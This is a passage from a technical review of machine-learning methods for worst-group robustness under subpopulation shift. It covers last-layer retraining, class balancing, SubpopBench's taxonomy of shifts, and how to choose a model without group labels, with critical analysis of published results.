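If the fault lies in the last layer, balancing may be needed only there. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) trained networks by ERM, then refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which they balanced by class, by group (which is DFR) or not at all. For comparison, they trained a whole network with class reweighting on the training set and that half combined.

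| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, class reweighting | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 | 63.0 |
| Last layer, class balancing | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 77.9 |
| Last layer, group balancing (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 | 83.0 |

Class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without class balancing. It still trailed DFR by about 5 percentage points on average, and by 13.3 points on CelebA.

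Waterbirds also makes class balancing look closer to DFR on average than it is on the other three datasets. Its validation set is split evenly between backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the two bottom rows describe the same mixture. Building such a held-out set in practice would require knowing the backgrounds. Without Waterbirds, class balancing reaches 91% of DFR's accuracy, and the mean gap grows to 6.9 points.

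LaBonte and colleagues tried to close the gap with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). This method compares the finished network with an earlier stage of its training and picks up to 500 held-out examples on which the two disagree most. It then adjusts the last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced. The mean rose to 81.7%, only 1.3 points below DFR, and the CelebA score rose from 73.7% to 83.9%.

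So a specialised label-free method can beat plain class balancing, at least in its inventors' tests. When they picked the held-out examples at random, the method still reached 80.2% on CelebA, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so choosing the right examples may explain only part of the gain. SELF also benefited from tuning with validation group labels, which class-balanced retraining did not use.

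The most surprising result came from a method that needed no separate validation data. LaBonte and colleagues set aside 5% of the training set, trained the network on the other 95% with class reweighting, and refitted the last layer on the 5%, again with the classes balanced. Compared with class reweighting on the full training set, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, with fixed settings and no group labels. The method helped on every dataset except MultiNLI. They called it a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since the 5% was just as unbalanced as the rest.

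Hill and colleagues, including two of the three 2023 authors, have since attributed the gains from refitting the last layer to group balance. They varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 1:20 to 1:1, separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data and the class balance fixed. They also gave the ERM baseline the held-out data, so that both methods had the same amount of data. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set had better-balanced groups than the training set, and it hurt when the balance was worse. On the standard datasets, refitting without any balancing never clearly improved on ERM.

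By their account, the large gains of 2023 came from two sources. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the more balanced validation set. This explains the results in the table above, but not the improvement on Waterbirds in the experiment with 5% of the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the baseline was unusually weak because class reweighting of the whole network had damaged it. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes brought the network back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model, and exceeded that level only with a few combinations of balancing methods.

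### When class balancing makes things worse

The damage to the baseline is a general risk. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues trained larger image networks and BERT with standard settings until they fitted the training data almost completely. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual. When they reweighted the classes by drawing examples of the rarer class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. Multiplying the loss of the rarer class instead had the same effect.

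These are the two datasets with the most unequal classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the smallest group in the rarer class, such as the 1,387 blond men, because it is trained on the same few examples so often. They did not isolate this cause, but the explanation is consistent with Hill and colleagues' finding that class balancing is safe when only the last layer is trained, since a single layer on fixed features has much less capacity to memorise images.

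Early stopping appears to prevent the collapse, which helps explain why the collapse is absent from Idrissi and colleagues' table. Their class reweighting also peaked early and then declined, but they used validation group labels to choose the stopping point. Their favourable scores for class reweighting therefore depend on labels that a user of class balancing may not have.

The collapse also matters for JTT, whose use of early mistakes is based on the assumption that worst-group accuracy rises during training. The method is not justified where worst-group accuracy falls instead.

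Class subsampling avoids the repetition, and it was the best form of class balancing on CelebA in the 2024 experiments, at 74.1%. It keeps all the blond men and removes examples only from the larger class, which has no small group. The CelebA result contradicts Idrissi and colleagues' advice against class subsampling, which they based on results across all four datasets. Class subsampling did harm on Waterbirds in both studies.

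LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which they discarded part of the larger class, then drew equally from both classes. This reached 77.6% on CivilComments with the larger class cut to three times the size of the smaller, and 81.1% on Waterbirds with it cut to twice the size. Both scores beat either subsampling or reweighting alone, but plain subsampling remained better on CelebA. They chose these ratios using validation group labels.

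When Hill and colleagues used group labels to balance groups instead of classes, reweighting still led to a collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, and multiplying the loss did so on MultiNLI as well. Even DFR was sensitive to the kind of balancing. On CelebA, it consistently did better with subsampled groups than with reweighted ones, however the underlying network was trained.

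## Which kinds of shift the methods handle

In SubpopBench, withholding all group labels lowers a reweighted model's worst-group accuracy by 20 points on CelebA, but by only 2 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the kind of shift in each dataset. They distinguish four kinds, which they define by splitting the probability of a class into factors.

### Splitting a prediction into three factors

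Suppose that core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the shape of a bird, and an attribute $a$, such as the background, fully describe an image $x$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}},a)}\,P(y).$$

The numerator of the fraction equals $P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)\,P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ and the denominator equals $P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$, so

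$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

The attribute term is large when the attribute is more common in class $y$ than among all examples with the same core features. Yang and colleagues assume that the core term is the same in training and test, so a shift can affect predictions only through the attribute and class terms.

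The formula is easier to use as a comparison of two classes, because the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y'\mid x)}=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid y',x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{P(y')}.$$

Suppose the shape of a blurred bird in the Waterbirds training set fits both classes equally well, so the core ratio is 1. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, a class ratio of 0.30. If the bird is on water, the attribute ratio is 19, because water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 5.7 to 1 that it is a waterbird, a probability of 85%. If the bird is on land, the probability is 1.6%. In the test set, both backgrounds are equally common in each class, so the attribute ratio is 1 and the correct probability is about 23% on either background.

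This example works only because the bird is blurred. If the bird's shape settles the class, the background can't change the answer, however strong the correlation. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore the background of every clear image, but real networks don't. The formula describes the direction in which the training data bias an uncertain classifier, but not why a network stays uncertain about a clearly visible bird. That depends on which features are easier to learn, as Nam and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits suggest.

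### Four types of shift

Each type is a particular way for the attribute term or the class term to differ between training and test.

- **Spurious correlation:** in training, but not in test, an attribute is much more common in one class than the core features alone would predict: $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$. CelebA is an example, because women are far more common among blond people than among the others.
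- **Attribute imbalance:** within a class, some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, but equally common in test. MIMIC-CXR contains over 300,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and the task is to recognise patients with no illness. The attribute has six values, which combine race and gender. The largest group makes up 22.6% of the training set and the smallest 2.6%.
- **Class imbalance:** $P(y)$ differs greatly between classes in training but not in test. CheXpert poses the same task with X-rays from Stanford, where about nine in ten images belong to one class.
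- **Attribute generalization:** some attribute values never occur with a class in training, but do in test. NICO++ has 60 classes of images and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed from the training set every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images.

To measure the degree of spurious correlation, they use normalised mutual information between attribute $A$ and class $Y$,

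$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. It is 0 when class and attribute are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11 and CheXpert less than 0.001. For imbalance they divide the entropy of the classes, or of the attribute values, by its maximum, so that 1 means perfectly even. The classes score 0.97 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.61 in CelebA and 0.47 in CheXpert. Attribute generalization gets only a yes or no, according to whether the test set contains a group that is absent from training.

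Yang and colleagues mark six of the twelve datasets as having two or three types of shift. Several of the others also mix types, though more mildly. They mark MultiNLI, for instance, only for attribute imbalance, although its negation words also correlate with contradictions. The mutual information between the two is just 0.04, because negation words are rare.

### The label gap for each type

| Dataset | Main type | Method | Full group labels | Validation labels only | No group labels |
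|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation | ERM | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| | | Reweighting | 89.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | Class imbalance | ERM | 50.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| | | Reweighting | 75.7 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | ERM | 68.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| | | Group DRO | 74.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| NICO++ | Attribute generalization | ERM | 37.6 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| | | Reweighting | 41.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

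The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent. Reweighting and Group DRO use groups in the full-label column and classes in the other two. For the full-label column, Yang and colleagues also selected models using the test set, so its scores are upper bounds. ERM never trains on group labels, so its drop between the first two columns comes only from the change in how they selected the model.

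**Spurious correlation.** On CelebA, reweighting lost 8.2 points without group labels for training and another 11.9 without them for validation. ERM doesn't train on group labels but also lost 5.0 points at the first step, so test-set selection may account for a good part of the 8.2. Class reweighting with no group labels still beat ERM by 12.0 points, probably because CelebA also has unequal classes.

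Class reweighting barely improved worst-group accuracy on CXRMultisite, a semi-synthetic pneumonia detection dataset with a stronger correlation. By design, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from another, and only 1.7% of all patients have pneumonia. ERM classified every patient as healthy, for an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Class reweighting raised the average of the two class accuracies from 50% to 90.3%, but worst-group accuracy was only 0.3%. A classifier that relied only on the hospital would score 90% and zero on these two measures, so the network had probably learned to do this. Reweighting by group reached a worst-group accuracy of 19.4%, with an uncertainty of 7.9 points, which is a large label gap but still too low for the classifier to be usable.

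**Class imbalance.** On CheXpert, class labels were nearly enough. Reweighting lost only 2.0 points without group labels. The change in model selection alone lowered ERM's score by 8.5 points, so group labels may have contributed nothing to the reweighting itself. Reweighting with class labels also did better than JTT, which guesses groups from a first model's mistakes and scored 60.4% without group labels.

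MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict whether a patient will die from hospital notes, fits the same pattern. Without group labels, ERM scored 24.2% and class reweighting scored 65.5%. Balanced softmax, which adjusts the network's scores for class size, reached 73.1% under all three conditions, and no method did better with full labels.

**Attribute imbalance.** The gain over ERM disappears without group labels. On MIMIC-CXR, Group DRO beat ERM by 5.5 points with full labels and fell 1.2 points behind without them. Test-set selection explains little of this, because ERM's scores differ by at most 0.4 points. Class balancing has little to correct, since the classes are only mildly unequal and every group of patients appears in both.

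With full labels, Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group but not the average across groups. With every group weighted equally, its average accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 77.2% for ERM. Whether the improvement justifies paying for labels depends on how much the worst group matters.

The pattern is similar on MultiNLI. With full labels, Group DRO scored 76.0% and ERM scored 66.8%. With validation labels, they scored 69.3% and 69.5%, and with no labels, 64.1% and 66.4%.

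**Attribute generalization.** Two of the three datasets of this type have no group labels, so they have no label gap to measure, and "worst group" means worst class. ImageNetBG tests whether a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of nine kinds of object still works when the backgrounds are random. ERM scored 81.0% in the full-label column and 76.8% in the others. The 4.2-point difference must come from test-set selection, since there were no group labels to withhold.

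Living17 belongs to BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's photograph classes into broader ones. A classifier learns 17 kinds of living thing from some subclasses and is tested on others, as if it learned "bear" from brown bears and then had to recognise polar bears. Without group labels, ERM's worst-class accuracy was 5.7%, about the same as random guessing. Its average accuracy was 27.7%. Yang and colleagues trained these networks without pretraining, which probably contributed to the low scores.

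The best label-free score on Living17 was 9.3%, from a method that keeps the features fixed and refits the classifier with reweighted classes. The classes are the same size, so reweighting them changes nothing. The improvement must come from the extra training or from the settings that the random search happened to try.

NICO++ has group labels, but they helped little because reweighting cannot make up for a group missing from the training data. With full labels, reweighting beat ERM by 4.3 points. Without them, it fell 10.0 points behind ERM, and only DFR (38.0%) and balanced softmax (35.6%) scored above ERM (35.0%).

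These NICO++ figures are very noisy. ERM did better with validation labels (40.0%) than with test-set selection (37.6%), which ought to be an upper bound. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible for a group with the intended 50 test images. The worst group must have been smaller, so a single image would have moved its score by more than two points. The validation set also includes the groups missing from training, so an experimenter with validation labels can pick a model that happens to do well on them, which would not be possible for a truly unforeseen group.

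Better pretraining may help more than any of these algorithms. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, by ERM on NICO++ without group labels. It scored 33.3% when pretrained on the standard 1.2 million ImageNet images and 50.0% when pretrained on 14 million, possibly because the larger collection already contains many of the missing combinations.

### Balancing the features or the classifier

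Earlier work with DFR suggested that ERM learns good enough features but weights them badly. To see whether this holds for every type of shift, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They trained each part either normally, with balanced sampling, or with reweighting, then averaged the results over the datasets for each type of shift.

| Change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
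|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Balancing the representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, nearly all of the benefit of balancing comes from applying it to the classifier rather than the features. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that specialised methods barely improve on ERM's features. It also explains why two-stage methods such as DFR had the highest averages in SubpopBench without group labels. Under attribute generalization, balancing did not help when applied to either the classifier or the features.

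Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the attribute imbalance column that ERM's features are not good enough for this type of shift and that better features bring notable gains. The evidence for this is weak, because a gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the differences Idrissi and colleagues' random searches produced between nearly identical procedures on MultiNLI.

The zero for classifier balancing may also have a simpler explanation. In this experiment, "balanced" means balanced by group where group labels are available and by class where they are not, and SubpopBench withholds group labels by default. If the default applied here, the balancing would have done little to correct the imbalance between attributes.

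SubpopBench's other results make this more likely. Classifier retraining (CRT) learns the features by ERM and then refits only the classifier on balanced data. With full group labels, CRT scored 71.0% on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 71.6% for reweighting the whole network. On MultiNLI, CRT scored 70.7%, ERM 66.8% and reweighting 68.8%. These are the only two datasets that Yang and colleagues mark as having only attribute imbalance. On both, balancing the classifier by group gave most or all of the gain from reweighting the whole network. Test-set selection affects all of these scores, including ERM's.

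So the features may be adequate for attribute imbalance too, and group labels may be needed to find the right weights for them. But Group DRO's 76.0% on MultiNLI is well above CRT's score, so something beyond the last layer may matter there.

### How well the framework fits the data

The four types are a useful vocabulary, but the assumptions behind them hold only roughly.

The core term isn't constant, because its denominator, $P(x_{\text{core}})$, is an average over the classes and so depends on how common each class is. Suppose a pattern on an X-ray is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, the core term for "sick" is $3/(0.1\times3+0.9\times1)=2.5$. If half of them are sick, it is 1.5, even though neither the disease nor its appearance has changed. This problem is minor because comparing two classes avoids it.

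A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues' formula does not imply their claim that attribute imbalance lowers the model's confidence on underrepresented attributes. If a group of patients is equally rare among the sick and the healthy, the attribute ratio is 1 and the prediction stays the same. Confidence also can't fall for every class at once, since the class probabilities must sum to one. If a rare attribute does harm a network, the likelier cause is that the network had too few training examples to learn what the class looks like in that group. The decomposition leaves out this difficulty because it describes ideal predictions from known distributions.

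With several attributes, the framework multiplies together one term per attribute, which requires the attributes to be independent. SubpopBench doesn't test this assumption, because it uses a single attribute per dataset and merges race and gender into one. Real attributes are often correlated, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another. They also leave out label errors.

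Finally, they assign each dataset to its dominant type before averaging. But mutual information and entropy are on different scales, so it is unclear what makes one type dominant. CelebA has a mutual information of only 0.11 and quite unequal classes, and both contribute to its errors, according to the earlier arithmetic on class balancing. CheXpert's attribute values are slightly less even than MIMIC-CXR's (0.85 versus 0.90), but class imbalance far outweighs this difference.

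The measures also don't predict very well how much a shift will hurt performance. Measured by mutual information, the correlation in CelebA is about a sixth as strong as in Waterbirds, yet ERM without labels scored lower on CelebA (57.6% compared with 69.1%). This may be partly because the measures don't account for how easily a network can detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this omission, though they expect most of these attributes to be easy to detect.

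The averages by type are therefore best read as describing only these twelve datasets. The class imbalance result is the most convincing because it is large and appears in both X-rays and hospital notes.

### Shifts inside a group

All four types of shift change only how common each group is, not the examples within it. However, the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and these may not be typical of waterbirds on land in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends Group DRO to this case.

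An ambiguity set is the set of test distributions that a method guards against. For Group DRO it contains every mixture $\sum_g\beta_gP_g$ of the training groups. Jo and colleagues also let each group change:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_gQ_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\ \text{for every } g\Big\},\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The condition on $W_\infty$, a version of the Wasserstein distance, means that one can turn the training group $P_g$ into the new group $Q_g$ without moving any example farther than $\varepsilon_g$. Jo and colleagues measure this distance between the features that enter the network's last layer, and don't allow an example to change class. The method minimises the worst loss over both the mixture and these movements. With $\varepsilon=0$, it is the same as Group DRO.

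The new method allows larger shifts for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, the shift allowed for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ shrinks with group size at the same rate, but it only adds a constant to a group's loss. The new method trains on shifted features, so it can also affect how the network treats images unlike those it has seen. Jo and colleagues chose a Wasserstein distance for this reason, since some common alternatives, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, could only reweight the existing examples.

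One paper tests its method by splitting standard datasets so that the minority group differs between the training and test sets, without adding artificial noise. It reports that existing robust methods consistently failed in these settings, while its own method still performed well and also did better on the standard benchmarks. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since the same researchers designed both the method and the new tests.

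The idea is also relevant to unseen groups. Living17 has no recorded attributes, so each class is a single group, and a switch from familiar subclasses to new ones is a shift within that group. A method of this kind could help if the new subclasses lie close to the old ones in feature space. However, ERM's low accuracy on Living17 suggests that the features fail to capture what the subclasses share, in which case the method would help less. The method extends what group labels can do, but it still needs them in training.

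### Which groups to collect data for

Where algorithms can't make up for missing or rare examples, researchers can collect more of them. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether all groups need to be equally large, which is the obvious aim.

They start from a simple model with two classes and one binary attribute, which make four groups. The core feature and the attribute feature each follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class or the attribute. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easy it is to tell the two classes, or the two attribute values, apart. Training produces the linear classifier that is most accurate on the training mixture. Let $\tau$ be the weight it puts on the attribute relative to the core feature, and $b$ its bias towards the positive class. Written so that it applies to all four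 groups, its accuracy on a group is

$$\text{Acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+s\,\tau\,m_2+y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $y=\pm1$ is the class, and $s$ is $1$ if the attribute agrees with the class and $-1$ if it doesn't. Reliance on the attribute ($\tau>0$) helps the groups where the two agree and harms the others.

With balanced training data, $\tau=0$ and $b=0$, and if $m_1=m_2=2$, accuracy is 92.1% in every group. Many unbalanced mixtures are nearly as good when measured by average accuracy over the four groups. Pan and colleagues computed this average for a grid of 117,649 training mixtures, and a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%.

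Worst-group accuracy is more sensitive than average accuracy to a small weight on the attribute. With a weight of $\tau=0.1$ and $b=0$, the classifier's accuracy is 93.9% where attribute and class agree and 89.7% where they don't. The average is 91.8%, only 0.3 points below its value at balance, but worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points lower. The average hardly moves near balance because gains in some groups almost cancel the losses in others. Pan and colleagues optimise the average because it is smooth, and report that optimising worst-group accuracy gave similar recommendations in their experiments.

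They then trained networks on 343 mixtures of the groups in each of four datasets, which were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars (cars on urban or rural backgrounds). The best tenth included many unbalanced mixtures, and some beat the balanced one. In the theoretical model, no mixture can beat the balanced one on a balanced test set, so these results reflect either something the model leaves out or luck, which is likely to favour a few of the 343 mixtures. Hill and colleagues found that models trained on MultiNLI do better with unequal groups, which suggests that not all such results are luck. The smallest group made up 1.6% of the data, so the experiment did not cover missing groups or groups as rare as those in the original Waterbirds and CelebA.

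Pan and colleagues describe a mixture by three numbers: the share of the positive class and, for each class, the share of examples whose attribute agrees with it. The gradient of average accuracy with respect to these numbers shows which small change to the mixture would help most, which is the more practical result for someone collecting data. The gradient often points roughly towards balance. It deviates most from that direction when nearly all the data belong to one class, which suggests that the order in which one corrects class and attribute imbalance can matter.

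On all four datasets, following the gradient improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance from three starting mixtures, which were chosen because theory predicted a large difference. These cases show that the method can help, but not how often. A user also needs to know the current group proportions and estimate $m_1$ and $m_2$ from a trained model, and the calculation becomes harder with every added attribute.

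Pan and colleagues also used the gradient to choose a target mixture for resampling existing data. They took 9,000 images from a version of Waterbirds with one of the three starting mixtures. Oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups, gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% with a balanced target and 54.1% with the gradient's target. Subsampling, which discards examples from large groups, gave 83.7% and 84.8%. The choice of resampling method mattered more than the target mixture. The paper also lists an average accuracy of 77.7% for balanced subsampling, which must be an error because an average over groups cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

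The same idea can reduce the number of rare examples that last-layer retraining needs. Pan and colleagues replaced the balanced held-out data of DFR and SELF with an unbalanced set of the same size, and reported little or no loss in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

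## Choosing a model without group labels

Each combination of settings and each stopping point in training gives a different candidate model. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and trained for up to 360 passes through the training data, which gave as many as 18,000 candidates per method, not counting repeat runs. Researchers choose the final model by ranking the candidates on a score, and if that score uses group labels, the final model depends on them too.

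The dependence on group-labelled validation data is strongest for methods that try to correct for groups that are not labelled in the training data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) points out that JTT's first training run needs careful tuning on a group-labelled validation set, because JTT uses that run's mistakes in place of group labels.

Two Waterbirds classifiers show what can go wrong without such a set. Classifier A is the ordinary network from the first table, which correctly classifies 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Classifier B is hypothetical and correctly classifies 94% of each group.

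| Backgrounds in the validation set | Score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, as in training | Average accuracy | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| | Worst-class accuracy | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Evenly split within each class | Average accuracy | 85.9 | 94.0 |
| | Worst-class accuracy | 84.5 | 94.0 |

On the skewed validation set, A does better on both scores, although its worst-group accuracy is 21 points lower than B's. On the evenly split set, B does better on both. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) points out that when validation data mirror the training data, the spurious correlation holds in both, so a model that exploits it scores well in validation. The paper measures the resulting loss with a "Price of Unawareness", which exceeds 1 when choosing a model without group labels gives lower worst-group accuracy than choosing with them.

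### The cost of choosing by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues repeated their selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The scores below are mean worst-group accuracies over their four datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
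| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

JTT went from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind it, so any benefit it had in this comparison depended on validation labels. ERM lost 15.6 points, even though its training had not changed.

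Labels used only for validation also helped more than labels used only for training. Plain ERM chosen with group labels scored 73.5%, while the best method trained with group labels but chosen by average accuracy scored 68.4%. Validation also requires fewer labels, since these four validation sets are between 12% and 40% of the size of the training sets by Yang and colleagues' counts. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group information matters most for choosing a model.

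The comparison somewhat understates the value of training labels, because anyone who had labelled a whole training set could hold part of it back for validation instead of relying on average accuracy. Average accuracy is also a weak rule when classes are unequal in size, as they are in three of the four datasets, and Idrissi and colleagues tested no other label-free rule.

### Worst-class accuracy as a stopping rule

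Yang and colleagues tested 14 rules that need no group labels. For each training run, they used each rule to pick a stopping point from the validation scores, then compared its worst-group accuracy on the test set with the best achieved at any stopping point in that run. Picking the stopping point with the highest worst-class accuracy lost an average of 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy over the twelve datasets, while picking the one with the highest overall accuracy lost 10.2. Worst-class accuracy was the best rule on ten of the datasets.

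The table orders the datasets by how even their classes are, using the normalised entropy described earlier, where 1 means equal classes.

| Dataset | Evenness of classes | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Loss with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 0.12 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.45 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
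| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| NICO++ | 0.98 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Worst-class accuracy has a large advantage only where the classes are unequal in size. Its advantage is 30.5 points on CheXpert, but only 0.2 to 2.9 points on the five datasets at the bottom of the table, whose classes are nearly equal. This suggests that the rule works mostly by rejecting models that perform poorly on the smaller class, which is a different problem from performing poorly on a group within a class. CXRMultisite has unequal classes but doesn't show a large advantage, though every rule lost at least 6.2 points there.

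Yang and colleagues compared stopping points within a run, so their figures leave out losses from choosing bad settings, and a run with bad settings may have no good stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues' figures include those losses, so the difference between the two sets of figures does not measure the benefit of a better rule. On the four datasets that the two studies share, stopping by overall accuracy lost 10.8 points on average, compared with 16.5 when Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy to choose both settings and stopping points. A gap in this direction is to be expected, though the methods also differ.

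Some of the 2.4-point loss is not caused by missing group labels. The loss is measured against selection on the test set, and even selection on a validation set with group labels would sometimes yield a slightly different model.

### What the small average loss hides

In SubpopBench's main experiment, Yang and colleagues drew 16 combinations of settings for each method and chose one by worst-group accuracy on validation data, or by worst-class accuracy when they withheld the group labels. They report that withholding the labels lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average, and contrast this with earlier losses of "over 20%". They cite Idrissi and colleagues for that figure, but in those results only class subsampling lost more than 20 points.

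They conclude that validation group labels may be unnecessary with a good selection rule. The results on individual datasets support this much less well. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy with validation group labels, then without them.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 → 57.6 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 69.5 → 66.4 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 41.7 → 41.7 |
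| JTT | 66.0 → 48.3 | 64.3 → 51.0 | 68.4 → 65.1 | 71.0 → 71.2 | 60.4 → 60.4 |
| Class reweighting | 81.5 → 69.6 | 69.9 → 59.3 | 67.8 → 64.2 | 72.5 → 71.9 | 73.8 → 73.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 → 68.3 | 69.5 → 61.5 | 69.3 → 64.1 | 73.1 → 73.1 | 75.1 → 74.7 |
| DFR | 86.3 → 73.7 | 66.5 → 64.4 | 63.8 → 63.8 | 89.0 → 89.0 | 75.4 → 75.8 |

Group DRO treats classes as groups in both conditions, so its loss of 10.2 points on CelebA comes from selection alone. DFR's loss of 12.6 points probably comes from both selection and training, because DFR also uses validation labels to balance the data for its last layer. JTT's loss of 17.7 points is the largest but the least certain, since its score with labels varied by 11.9 points between runs. Without labels, JTT scored 9.3 points below ERM.

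Worst-class accuracy is a poor selection criterion on CelebA because blond men make up only 5.7% of blond people in the training set. If the validation set has a similar mixture, raising accuracy on blond men by 30 points raises accuracy on the blond class by only 1.7 points, and a slightly better result on blond women can outweigh that. JTT's test results fit this explanation. Selecting its model without group labels improved accuracy on both classes, raising their average from 82.7% to 92.4%, but reduced accuracy on blond men, the worst group.

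CXRMultisite also makes the average loss look smaller than it should, because apparent gains on this dataset offset real losses on other datasets. In the summary tables, withholding validation labels appears to raise Group DRO's score on CXRMultisite from 49.2% to 59.2%, class reweighting's from 51.9% to 61.4% and JTT's from 50.1% to 57.9%. In the detailed tables, their worst-group accuracies are 0.0%, 0.3% and 0.0% both with and without those labels, so the summary figures for this dataset evidently do not measure worst-group accuracy.

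Leaving out CXRMultisite changes Group DRO's mean from 65.6% to 67.1% with validation labels, and from 64.5% to 65.0% without them. The mean loss from going without labels therefore rises from 1.1 points to 2.1. Nearly all of that loss comes from CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, where it averages 7.8 points. Gains and losses nearly cancel on the other eight datasets, two of which, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no group labels to withhold. Someone deciding whether to label a validation set should expect a loss either near zero or well above the 2-point mean, depending on the data.

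### Group information in the validation split

Waterbirds shows almost no loss in the table above, but Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in its validation set evenly between the two backgrounds. The validation set therefore contains group information even without the group labels, so even average accuracy can identify the better model, as in the example of classifiers A and B.

The split is also why DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds both with and without group labels. Balancing the classes of this validation set also balances the groups, as in LaBonte and colleagues' last-layer experiments, so the last layer is trained on nearly the same data in both conditions.

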